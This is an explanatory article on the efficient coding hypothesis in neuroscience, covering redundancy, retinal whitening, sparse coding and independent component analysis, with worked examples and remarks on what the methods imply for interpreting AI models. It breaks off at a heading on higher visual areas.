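# Efficient coding explanations of neural tuning, and what they teach about interpreting AI models

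## What does it mean to say that a neuron codes efficiently?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that neurons represent an animal's natural surroundings in a way that carries as much useful information as possible with limited resources. It grew out of the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Neuroscientists have since used it to explain why cells in the eye, the visual cortex and the brain's navigation system respond to the things they do. They still disagree about how far the explanation holds, partly because a cell could have the same responses for other reasons. Researchers who look inside artificial neural networks now face much the same problem with the patterns they find there.

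A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Most neurons send brief, all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, and the number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. Some, including many in the eye, instead respond with a voltage that varies continuously. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it, such as light in one small patch of the scene. Its tuning curve shows how its average response changes with one variable, such as the orientation of a bar or the animal's position in a room.

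An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result to produce a number called its activation. Engineers usually train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on some examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Units have receptive fields and tuning curves in the same sense as neurons. To find out what a group of neurons or units represents, researchers often fit a linear decoder (or probe), a weighted sum of the activities that estimates some variable.

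### Entropy and redundancy

In information theory a message carries more information the less likely it was. A message with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a message that was certain to come carries nothing and one with a chance of one in four carries 2 bits. Entropy is the average over all the messages that a source can produce:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, $H$, depends on the probabilities of the symbols, not on their meanings. For a fixed set of symbols, it is highest when all the symbols are equally common and no symbol helps predict another. This maximum is the capacity, $C$, and the redundancy is the fraction of it that is unused, $1 - H/C$.

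Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, illustrates redundancy with written English. Twenty-six letters and a blank could carry about 4.75 bits per character if all were used equally often. Since E is common and Z is rare, the real letter frequencies allow only 4.03 bits. Letters also predict their neighbours (an H often follows a T), and Shannon estimated about 1.4 bits after accounting for this. English is therefore about 70 per cent redundant. Unequal use of the letters accounts for some 15 percentage points, and the dependence between them for 55. A nervous system can waste capacity in the same two ways, when a cell hardly ever uses some of its response levels and when neighbouring cells repeat each other. Neuroscientists mostly use "redundancy" to mean the repetition, the part of a set of signals that one could predict from the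 other signals.

### From pictures to nerve fibres

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, measured the redundancy of a picture with a guessing game. The picture showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, and was divided into a grid of 50 rows and 80 columns. A subject went through the 4,000 cells in order, guessing the colour of each until the guess was right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people who played made between 13 and 26. From this Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, whereas 4,000 unrelated cells in three colours could hold 6,340.

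The drawing was deliberately simple, so the percentage is a poor guide to real scenes. The more lasting result was that people made their errors at the borders between colours, and above all at corners, where a border changes direction, because they could infer everything else from what they had already seen. Attneave also drew a recognisable sleeping cat by picking the 38 points where its outline bent most and joining them with straight lines. Attneave suggested that a major function of perception is to strip away redundancy and describe the scene more compactly.

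Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied the idea to nerve cells. Barlow complained that physiologists were describing sensory relays, where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, without knowing what the relays were for, much as one might describe a wing without knowing that birds fly. Barlow suggested three possible functions. A relay might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal, like the small moving object at which a frog snaps. It might be a filter that other parts of the brain can adjust. Or it might recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Barlow thought that all three could be true together but gave most space to recoding.

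Barlow measured a code's efficiency by how few spikes it used. A relay that recodes well answers common inputs with few spikes and keeps the outputs that need more spikes for rare inputs. In Barlow's example, two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two fibres leave it, and B hardly ever fires without A. Suppose, for illustration, that both input fibres are silent 80 per cent of the time, both fire 12 per cent, A fires alone 7 per cent and B fires alone 1 per cent. Copying the messages unchanged takes 0.32 spikes on average. The most efficient code uses no spikes when both inputs are silent, two when B fires alone, and one, on different fibres, for each of the other two cases. It takes 0.21 spikes on average and loses no information, because each input still has its own output.

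One of the outgoing fibres in this code fires exactly when A and B differ. An experimenter who looked only at its response to A, or only at its response to B, would not understand it. Barlow therefore predicted that cells might be tuned to rather complex features of the input, that usual stimuli should produce fewer spikes, and that the code should change when the probabilities of the stimuli change. Barlow called these "orientating ideas" and said that the assumptions behind them (no noise, and a spike either present or absent in each short interval) were oversimple.

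### What a theorist has to choose

The efficient coding hypothesis alone does not predict the tuning of any particular cell. To derive a prediction, a theorist must specify a set of inputs, a penalty or limit on resource use, a model of the noise and a quantity to maximise.

A code that is best for one set of inputs can be poor for another, as Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) stress in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*. In practice, researchers usually use a collection of photographs to represent the animal's environment. They also have to decide how quickly the environment is supposed to shape the cell, because evolution is slow but some cells adjust within an experiment. Brenner and colleagues found that in the fly's motion-sensitive H1 neuron, the range of velocities the response covers scales with the spread of velocities in the stimulus. According to *Context dependent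 adaptation in a neural computation* (2025), this scaling maximises the information transmitted.

Some limit on the response is necessary because a cell with unlimited, perfectly distinct responses could carry unlimited information. The best distribution of responses depends heavily on the kind of limit. If the response has a ceiling, the best code uses all levels equally often. If the average response is fixed instead, perhaps because spikes use energy, the best distribution is exponential, with many weak responses and few strong ones. If the variance is fixed, the best distribution is a bell curve.

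Noise means that the same input can produce different responses. The information a response carries about the input, called the mutual information, is therefore the entropy of the response minus the entropy that remains when the input stays the same. Without noise, the second term is zero. Noise also makes some redundancy worth keeping because, as Atick points out, redundancy distinguishes signal from noise.

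Many theorists hold resource use fixed and look for the code that carries the most information, while Barlow kept the information nearly constant and looked for the code with the fewest spikes. One could instead maximise accuracy at some task, which can lead to different codes.

These choices give the theorist a lot of freedom. Simoncelli (2003), in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*, regards the loose definition of input and output as the most fundamental problem with the hypothesis, and gives an example. Baddeley and colleagues had found exponentially distributed firing rates in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys watching natural scenes, as efficient coding predicts if average firing is limited. A later study of one of the same areas, the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, found that only a minority of neurons fitted this prediction. De Polavieja then argued that the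 prediction holds only without noise, and that a theory with noise could account for the data. This may well be correct, but a misfit can count against efficient coding only if the theorist has fixed those choices beforehand.

### Laughlin's fly

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, did this for one type of cell, the large monopolar cell in the blowfly's compound eye. The cell sits directly behind the photoreceptors, and its voltage varies continuously with contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings. If $I$ is the light at the point and $I_0$ is the average around it, the contrast is $c = (I - I_0)/I_0$, which is −1 for complete darkness and 0 for a point of average brightness.

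The cell's voltage has a limited range. If the cell is too sensitive, moderate contrasts already push the voltage to its limits, so strong contrasts produce the same response. If it is not sensitive enough, nearly all contrasts produce voltages within a small part of the range, and faint differences are lost. The best response curve should lie somewhere between these extremes, and one can calculate it.

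Take a cell with only four distinguishable levels and contrasts between −1 and +1. Suppose first that each level covers an equal stretch of contrast. Faint contrasts are common and strong ones rare, so the levels might occur with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is then

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 3.32 + 2 \times 0.4 \times 1.32 \approx 1.72 \text{ bits.}$$

Four equally common levels would carry 2 bits. Moving the boundaries between the levels from −0.5, 0 and +0.5 to about −0.31, 0 and +0.31 would make them equally common, assuming contrasts are spread evenly within each of the original ranges. The two middle levels then cover narrower ranges of contrast and the two outer levels cover wider ones, with a quarter of the cases in each level.

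With a large number of levels the steps become a smooth curve. A small stretch of contrast $dc$ accounts for a fraction $P(c)\,dc$ of everything the fly encounters, and equal use of the levels requires that it take up the same fraction of the response range. Adding up these fractions from the darkest contrast gives the response

$$r(c) = r_{\max} \int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc'$$

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of natural contrasts below $c$. A contrast that exceeds 70 per cent of those in the fly's surroundings should therefore produce 70 per cent of the full response. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common and flat where they hardly occur. This assumes bright light, in which noise is small enough to ignore, and response levels that are equally easy to tell apart over the whole range.

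Laughlin obtained $P(c)$ from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then let the cells adapt to a steady background light, suddenly brightened or dimmed it, and averaged the responses to repeated steps of the same size. The measured points lie close to the predicted curve. Atick, who reproduces the plot, calls the agreement very good, while Laughlin writes more cautiously that the response "approximates" the cumulative distribution.

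An S-shaped curve alone would prove little, because any distribution with a single hump has an S-shaped cumulative curve, and any cell that levels off at both ends has an S-shaped response. The stronger evidence is where the curve rises and how steeply, because the scans of vegetation determine both, leaving only the ends of the range to adjust. Still, the test concerns one number per stimulus and leaves out time and neighbouring cells. Van Hateren, who later played natural sequences of light intensity to fly photoreceptors and large monopolar cells, observed that the theoretical models of the day handled the variability of outdoor scenes less well than real visual systems did. Conveying information also may not be the only goal that would favour such a curve.

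### Function, use and byproduct

If the match is as good as it looks, three separate questions remain. The first is how it came about, for instance whether natural selection fixed the strength of the connections or the cell adjusted to the contrasts it met during the fly's life. The second is whether anything favoured the curve because it carries more information. The third is what the cells further along do with the signal. People often confuse these questions and tend to use the word "function" for all of them.

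Here, a property's function is the effect for which evolution or training favoured it, and so explains why the property exists. A signal's use is what later stages of the system do with it, whatever its origin. A byproduct is a property that results from something else, such as wiring, a learning rule or the data, and that evolution or training did not favour for its own effect. For example, carrying oxygen is a function of haemoglobin. Haemoglobin's chemistry also makes blood red, which is a byproduct, but an animal that reacts to the flush in another's face uses that redness. In an artificial network, gradient descent takes the place of natural selection, so a unit's tuning has a function if training favoured it because it reduced the error.

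Relays might be byproducts, "mere accidents" of development that pass signals on without changing them much. Barlow found this possibility uninteresting but worth bearing in mind, and set it aside. Efficiency is a function only if it benefits the animal. The benefit is less obvious than in engineering, where waste uses up storage or transmission time. Atick suggests several possible benefits. One is getting information through a bottleneck, since old estimates put the intake of the human photoreceptors above 5 million bits per second and the capacity of visual perception at 40 to 50 bits per second. Another, which comes from Barlow, is easier learning. To notice that one event predicts another, an animal has to know how often the two would coincide by chance. If the brain's signals are independent, it can calculate this by multiplying two probabilities instead of storing a figure for every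 combination.

Showing that a system uses information takes more evidence than showing that the information is present. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether later stages could easily read its format, and whether it is actually used, meaning that it has a causal effect downstream. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, but they need much further processing before a linear decoder can read it out. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decodable form even though the texture has no bearing on finding food. Even information that is both relevant and decodable can go unused. A successful linear decoder therefore shows that the information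 is present in a convenient format, but showing that the system uses it requires evidence of a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

The efficient coding hypothesis doesn't specify how the animal uses the information its neurons encode. Simoncelli counts this as an advantage, because one need not guess the animal's tasks, and also as a limitation, because the tasks clearly matter. Barlow had already noticed a case where efficiency conflicts with a task. The brain needs to know the average amount of light entering the eye to control the size of the pupil, but an efficient code tends to subtract that average.

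## Why do natural images predict receptive fields in the eye and visual cortex?

Laughlin's curve describes one cell's response to the contrast at one point. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring photoreceptors produce similar signals, and an efficient code should avoid carrying the same information twice. Kersten measured this redundancy by asking people to guess missing pixels in photographs that had 16 grey levels. Each pixel could carry 4 bits, but Simoncelli and Olshausen report that Kersten estimated only about 1.4 bits per pixel from the guesses.

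Theorists can predict the general shape of receptive fields in the retina from correlations in brightness alone. These correlations aren't enough to predict receptive fields in the visual cortex, where successful models depend on edges and other structure that correlations don't capture.

### The spectrum of natural scenes

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A pattern's spatial frequency, $f$, is its number of cycles per degree of visual angle, and its power is the square of its amplitude. The gradual change from bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency, and the texture of bark has high frequencies. Averaged over all orientations, the power in natural images falls roughly as $1/f^p$, with estimates of $p$ typically near 2. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter.

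If $p$ is exactly 2, every doubling of frequency contributes the same amount of contrast. The patterns with frequency $f'$ and all possible orientations lie on a circle of circumference $2\pi f'$, so the total power between $f$ and $2f$ is

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{A}{f'^2}\, 2\pi f'\, df' = 2\pi A \ln 2,$$

where $A$ sets the overall contrast. The result does not depend on $f$. One would expect this if scenes had the same statistics at every viewing distance, and Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, did find such scale invariance in photographs taken in the woods. The cause is less clear. A single sharp edge already has a $1/f^2$ spectrum, but Ruderman, and later Lee and Mumford, argued that the fall-off depends on how the sizes and distances of objects are distributed. The predictions below need only the spectrum.

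### The best filter for the retina

The retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, send spikes to the brain through the optic nerve. In humans, the nerve has about a million fibres for some hundred million photoreceptors (Price and Gavornik, 2022, *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*), so removing correlations before this bottleneck looks worthwhile.

Correlations between points and the power spectrum are two descriptions of the same thing, and a flat spectrum means that different points are uncorrelated. Whitening is filtering that makes the spectrum flat. Let $S(f) = A/f^2$ be the power of the scene and $K(f)$ the filter's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$. The output power is $K(f)^2 S(f)$, which is constant if

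$$K(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{S(f)}} \propto f.$$

Between 1 and 8 cycles per degree the power of the scene falls 64-fold, so the gain has to rise eightfold.

This cannot go on indefinitely, because photoreceptors are noisy. If the noise has the same power, $N$, at every frequency, it eventually exceeds the falling power of the scene, and a whitening filter would mostly amplify noise. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, showed that their theory becomes equivalent to Barlow's redundancy reduction without noise but leads to very different filters with it. A simplified version of their solution multiplies the whitening filter by a Wiener filter, the standard engineering filter for suppressing noise, whose gain is $S/(S+N)$:

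$$K(f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}} \cdot \frac{S}{S+N} = \frac{\sqrt{A}\, f}{A + N f^2}.$$

The gain rises in proportion to $f$ at low frequencies and falls as $1/f$ at high frequencies. It peaks at $f = \sqrt{A/N}$, where the scene and the noise have equal power. The peak is at 10 cycles per degree if $A/N$ is 100, and at 2 cycles per degree if $A/N$ is 4.

In space, a simple filter of this kind subtracts from each pixel in a row the average of its two neighbours, so its weights are $-\tfrac12,\ 1,\ -\tfrac12$. For a row with brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, the output is −5 and +5 on either side of the step and 0 in the uniform regions, where one could guess each pixel from its neighbours. The filter's gain is $1 - \cos(2\pi f)$, with $f$ in cycles per pixel, so it rises from zero for uniform light to its maximum for the finest stripes. In two dimensions the neighbours form a ring, so the filter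 has a centre-surround field, where light in the middle and light around it have opposite effects. Many ganglion cells have such fields. Light in the centre excites ON cells and inhibits OFF cells.

The spectrum determines how strongly the filter should pass each frequency, but not where the crests of the different waves fall. If all the crests coincide at one point, the waves form a compact, symmetrical centre-surround field, but shifting them relative to one another can produce a sprawling field that whitens just as well. The derivation therefore also has to assume a preference for compact fields, perhaps because long connections use more resources.

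The receptive field should change in dim light because the signal is noisier. Photons arrive at random, so if a receptor catches $n$ of them on average, the count fluctuates by about $\sqrt{n}$. Noise power relative to the signal is therefore proportional to $1/n$, and a hundredfold drop in light lowers the peak spatial frequency tenfold. The centre widens and the surround becomes broad and shallow, until the cell mainly averages light over a larger area, which loses detail but recovers a weak signal.

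Atick and Redlich (*What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, 1992) turned this into predictions about human vision. At low spatial frequencies, the smallest visible difference in brightness should grow roughly in proportion to the background light (Weber's law). At high frequencies, it should grow only with the square root of the background light (the De Vries–Rose law). They compared the predicted curves with measurements of human contrast sensitivity. Simoncelli and Olshausen consider both these measurements and recordings from single cells consistent with the theory. But human sensitivity depends on the whole visual system, so we can't tell from it how much of the filtering happens in the retina.

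Physiologists have found that, as predicted, dimmer light weakens the surround and tends to enlarge the receptive field (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*). But the enlargement generally occurs at the switch from cone vision to rod vision, whereas the formula above predicts a gradual change.

The same reasoning applies to colour. The eye's three types of cone respond mainly to long, middle and short wavelengths, and their signals are correlated. Ruderman and colleagues looked for combinations of these signals that are uncorrelated in photographs of foliage. They found the sum of all three, the difference between the short-wavelength signal and the other two, and the difference between the long and middle signals. These resemble the opponent colour channels that physiologists and psychologists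 had measured, although the exact form of those channels varies between experiments.

### Tests in the retina and thalamus

Srinivasan and colleagues ran an early quantitative test in 1982 on the fly's first-order interneurons, which receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. They measured correlations in natural scenes, calculated how much inhibition from neighbouring photoreceptors would cancel them, and compared this with the inhibition they had recorded. Simoncelli and Olshausen call the agreement surprisingly good. But a match between a predicted filter and a measured one does not show that the cells' output is white when an animal looks at a natural scene.

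Dan, Atick and Reid tested that directly for correlations over time in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from individual neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. The power of natural scenes falls with temporal frequency roughly as it does with spatial frequency, but the power of the neurons' responses was nearly flat between 3 and 15 cycles per second. In 51 cells, it deviated from its midpoint by about 11 per cent on average.

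A flat spectrum alone would be weak evidence, since a neuron that fires at random has one too. Dan and colleagues therefore also used white noise, a flickering stimulus whose spectrum is flat. The output spectrum was then far from flat, with an average deviation of 51 per cent, and power rose with frequency. The theory requires the cells' gain to be roughly proportional to frequency, which would produce this rise and also cancel the slope of the spectrum of natural input.

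Dan and colleagues also measured the receptive fields with white noise and used them to predict the responses of 49 cells to short film clips. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.48, compared with almost zero when they paired predictions with the wrong clip. Responses to two sets of repeats of the same clip correlated only slightly better, so ordinary filtering explains most of the repeatable response. The study covered only X-cells, the roughly linear type that the theory describes. Whitening also failed below 3 cycles per second, because the cells respond to less than 200 milliseconds of past input, which is too short for such slow changes, and above 15, where they suggest whitening would amplify noise.

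The evidence for whitening across space is weaker. In salamander retinas responding to flicker with natural correlations, pairs of ganglion cells 300 micrometres apart were 92 per cent less correlated than the corresponding points of the stimulus. But the cells' centre-surround fields accounted for only about a quarter of this reduction. Random variation in the spikes contributed about 15 per cent, and the remaining 60 per cent came from the cells' high thresholds.

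A threshold reduces correlation because a cell fires only when its filtered input is unusually strong, and two cells with moderately correlated inputs often cross their thresholds at different times. High thresholds also improve efficiency when spikes are noisy and the average rate is low, because a weak response is then hard to tell from chance. A cell that averages 1.1 spikes per second carries the most information if it is silent 94.5 per cent of the time and fires rapidly for the rest. The typical salamander cell reached 73 per cent of the highest efficiency possible at its firing rate. However, raising the thresholds of several cells with similar inputs makes their outputs more redundant, even though they become less correlated. The salamander results thus support efficient coding as a goal, but not the claim that the surround is responsible for most of the reduction in correlation.

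Mammalian retinas may not be optimized for zero correlation in their output. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* reports that this output stays moderately correlated for stimuli ranging from white noise to natural films. However, the surround becomes slightly stronger when the input is more correlated, as whitening requires.

Vystrčilová and colleagues measured the effects of such changes in marmosets, small monkeys whose retinas resemble ours. They analysed 172 ganglion cells from two retinas: OFF midget, OFF parasol and ON parasol cells, and a mixed group of large OFF cells. Midget cells have small fields and parasol cells larger ones. They fitted two models to each cell, one to its responses to white noise and the other to its responses to natural films with simulated eye movements. Each model had a centre-surround filter followed by a simple nonlinear function. Filters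 fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to the other less well, which suggests that the fields adapt.

The changes seemed consistent with efficient coding. All four groups had stronger surrounds during films, and midget cells also had larger centres, which helps to suppress noise at high frequencies. The researchers then passed the films through the fitted filters and measured how much flatter the spectrum became. In ON parasol cells, the filters fitted to white noise flattened it by 3 per cent and those fitted to films by 10 per cent (the paper's discussion gives 5 and 13 per cent). The effect was negligible in the other three groups. Artificial filters of similar size, designed for whitening, flattened the spectrum by 88 per cent.

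The surrounds are evidently far too weak to whiten natural scenes by themselves, which agrees with the salamander results. Vystrčilová and colleagues infer that the surround has a purpose other than efficient coding. This inference seems too strong, because their calculation covers only the linear filter, not the information in the spikes, and they note that thresholds and small eye movements could do the whitening. The adaptation is also somewhat uncertain, since they had no third stimulus with which to measure the receptive fields under both conditions.

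Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, found that large, natural shifts of gaze can make marmoset and mouse ganglion cells fire together, even cells of different types. The joint firing signals that the eye has landed on a region with high local contrast. In their models, it arises from the nonlinear way ganglion cells combine their inputs. This redundancy could be useful to the animal, but a theory that the retina only removes correlations would not predict it.

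### Why correlations cannot explain the cortex

In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the LGN, many neurons respond best to an edge or bar with a particular orientation. The simplest, called simple cells, have receptive fields made of elongated strips side by side, some preferring light and others dark. These fields are localised (they cover a small part of the scene), oriented, and bandpass (they respond to a limited range of spatial frequencies).

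One way to try to derive receptive fields from correlations is principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern of weights whose output varies most over a set of images, then repeats the search among patterns at right angles to those already found. Each pattern $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $C$, which lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. This means $Cv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the pattern's output.

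Consider four pixels arranged in a ring. If the statistics are the same everywhere, the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Suppose it is 1 for a pixel with itself, 0.6 for neighbours and 0.4 for opposite pixels. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying it by a few patterns gives the following results:

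| Pattern | Cycles around the ring | Variance $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.6 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |

For example, the first row of $C$ times the last pattern is $1 - 0.6 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$. All four patterns are sampled sine waves, and their variance falls with frequency, as it does in photographs.

The numbers do not matter for this result. For a ring of $n$ pixels with covariance $c_d$ at distance $d$, multiplying $C$ by a wave with $k$ cycles gives, at pixel $x$,

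$$\sum_{d} c_d\, e^{2\pi i k (x-d)/n} = \left(\sum_d c_d\, e^{-2\pi i k d/n}\right) e^{2\pi i k x/n}.$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on $x$. The complex exponential is shorthand for a sine and a cosine. Sine waves are therefore principal components whatever the covariances are, and each wave extends around the whole ring. In a large photograph, where the borders matter little, the waves extend over the whole image.

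A V1 receptive field covers only a small patch of the image, and correlations alone don't explain why. Simoncelli and Olshausen mention several models that obtained oriented fields from correlations, but only with extra constraints such as locality or symmetry. Heidemann later applied principal component analysis to image patches that faded out towards their borders. Groups of the resulting components could form localised stripes like those in the receptive fields of simple cells, but the locality came from the fading window rather than from the image statistics.

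Correlations also miss most of what makes a scene recognisable. One can generate random images that have the same power spectrum as photographs, with every weighted sum of pixels following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), but these images contain no edges or contours. Photographs still have plenty of edges after whitening. Ruderman and Bialek found that their woodland images were strongly non-Gaussian, and that the images were still non-Gaussian after local linear filtering.

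The difference is clear in the output of oriented filters, which on photographs is usually close to zero and occasionally very large, because most places have no edge that matches the filter. Field called such a representation sparse. He varied the shape of Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade out with distance from their centre, and looked for those that gave the fewest large outputs. The best filters had frequency ranges and proportions similar to those of simple cells.

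### Sparse coding

Field's calculation started with oriented filters. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, instead let a network learn its own elements. The network describes a small image patch $I(x)$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i(x)$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$. It tries to reproduce the patch accurately while using few large coefficients. The quantity it minimises can be written as

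$$E = \sum_x \Big[ I(x) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x) \Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i g(a_i).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Simple choices for the penalty are $g(a) = |a|$ and $g(a) = \log(1 + a^2)$. For the same total power, both penalise many small coefficients more than a few large ones. For example, the absolute values of the pair (1, 0) add up to 1, while those of (0.71, 0.71) add up to 1.42.

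Learning alternates between two steps:

1. For each patch, the algorithm keeps the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients until $E$ is as small as possible. The elements compete, since once one has accounted for an edge, others gain little by becoming active.
2. The algorithm then keeps the coefficients fixed and changes each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error. If $r(x)$ is the part of the patch that the sum fails to reproduce, the change is $\Delta\phi_i(x) = \eta \langle a_i\, r(x) \rangle$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over patches.

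The algorithm also has to control the magnitude of the patterns. Otherwise it could double every pattern and halve every coefficient, which lowers the penalty without improving the code.

The training patches came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American north-west. A filter much like the retinal one above had already flattened the photographs' spectrum and removed the finest detail, so most of the correlations were gone. The patterns began as random noise. After training on hundreds of thousands of patches, they were localised, oriented and bandpass, varied in size and orientation, and strongly resembled the receptive fields of simple cells.

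This result was impressive because nobody had built edges into the network. The orientation came from the photographs and the preference for sparseness. The pattern that an element contributes to the reconstruction, $\phi_i$, is closely related to a receptive field, which is the pattern that drives a cell, but the two need not be identical, partly because the elements compete in the first step. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features in AI models, have a similar objective.

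A brain might prefer sparse codes because they keep most cells nearly silent at any moment, which could save energy. But *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* points out that information-theoretic efficiency is not the same as low energy use. Sparse coding includes a penalty on activity in its goal, which is an additional assumption.

### Independent component analysis

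Independent component analysis (ICA) finds similar receptive fields by making its outputs as independent as possible. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, since knowing one output must give no information about another, including whether it is likely to be large.

Suppose two hidden sources are each 0 in 80 per cent of cases, and $+\sqrt5$ or $-\sqrt5$ in 10 per cent each, independently of one another. Both have a variance of 1. Now compare them with two mixtures,

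$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mixtures also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0, so whitening cannot distinguish them from the sources. But when only one source is active, both mixtures are active. The average number of non-zero values at any time is 0.4 for the two sources and 0.68 for the two mixtures. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance, is higher for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails. It is 5 for the sources, 4 for the mixtures and 3 for a bell curve. An algorithm that rotates the whitened data until the kurtosis is highest will therefore recover the sources, which in this example are both the sparsest and the most independent description of the data.

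Suppose patches are sums of patterns plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the coefficients are independent, each with probability density $p(a)$. Minimising $E$, as Olshausen and Field's network does, then gives the most probable coefficients, provided that $\lambda g(a) = -2\sigma^2 \log p(a)$ up to a constant. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to assuming how often each coefficient value occurs. Standard ICA is the special case of this model with no noise and as many patterns as inputs.

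Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to photographs and obtained receptive fields like those of simple cells, as did van Hateren and van der Schaaf. Van Hateren and Ruderman then applied ICA to blocks of film, each 12 by 12 pixels and 12 frames long. Many of the resulting patterns were edges moving in one direction, like the receptive fields of V1 cells that respond to motion in a preferred direction.

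Despite its name, ICA does not make the responses to photographs fully independent. It assumes that images are sums of components, whereas near objects hide far ones. Simoncelli and Olshausen show what remains. When one filter responds strongly, a neighbouring one is more likely to respond strongly too, with either sign, so the correlation is zero but the spread of one response depends on the other. No further linear step can remove this. Simoncelli and Schwartz removed most of it by dividing each squared response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared responses:

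$$R_i = \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. When the weights are chosen to make responses to natural images as independent as possible, the formula also predicts how stimuli outside a V1 cell's classical receptive field suppress its response. This is useful evidence because the suppression is quite different from the shape of the receptive field.

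### Where the cortex and the models differ

Learned patterns resemble the receptive fields of simple cells but can differ greatly from them in detail. Ringach compared the two in macaque monkeys in 2002 and, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (Hunter and Hibbard, 2016), found that ICA patterns respond to a significantly narrower range of orientations and spatial frequencies than real cells. The learned patterns tend to have too many stripes, or stripes that are too long.

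The mismatch shrinks if the model uses a different penalty or many more elements than inputs. Olshausen proposed penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients, which Hunter and Hibbard say gives tuning as broad as in V1. Rehn and Sommer penalised the number of active elements instead of their strength, and obtained rounded fields as well as elongated ones. A network with as many elements as pixels needs nearly all of them to cover the possible patches, but a larger one can include more varied shapes. A larger network is also realistic, because V1 has far more neurons than input fibres. However, modellers who have seen the measured fields can adjust the penalty and the number of elements to match them, so a good match is weaker evidence than if it had been predicted in advance.

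Efficient coding can also be tested on vision with two eyes. A point in front of or behind the place where the eyes are looking falls on slightly different positions in the two retinas, and many V1 cells are tuned to this difference, called disparity. When researchers applied ICA to pairs of photographs, the resulting patterns responded most strongly to disparities that were whole or half multiples of their own wavelength (the width of one light and one dark stripe together). V1 cells show no such bias. Hunter and Hibbard then combined pairs of patterns in a model to imitate cells that respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. After training on 500,000 pairs of patches, the disparities its units responded to most strongly were still too restricted, and only a minority of the units distinguished disparities well.

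Researchers have also measured sparseness directly in the cortex. Vinje and Gallant found that V1 neurons responded more sparsely to natural scenes. This fits the theory but does not show that V1 is as sparse as it could be, or that learning made it so. Berkes, White and Fiser expected sparse coding to increase with visual experience and wakefulness, but found that ferrets' responses to natural films became less sparse as the animals gained visual experience, and that rats' responses were sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake.

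Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that sparseness can also fall during learning in some sparse coding models, for example when each model neuron adjusts itself to maintain a target firing rate. These models still develop realistic receptive fields and fairly sparse activity. The ferret data therefore don't refute sparse coding, though they do rule out the simple version in which learning steadily makes the cortex sparser. The resemblance between model and real fields also doesn't show how much a code gains from orientation tuning.

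### Higher visual areas

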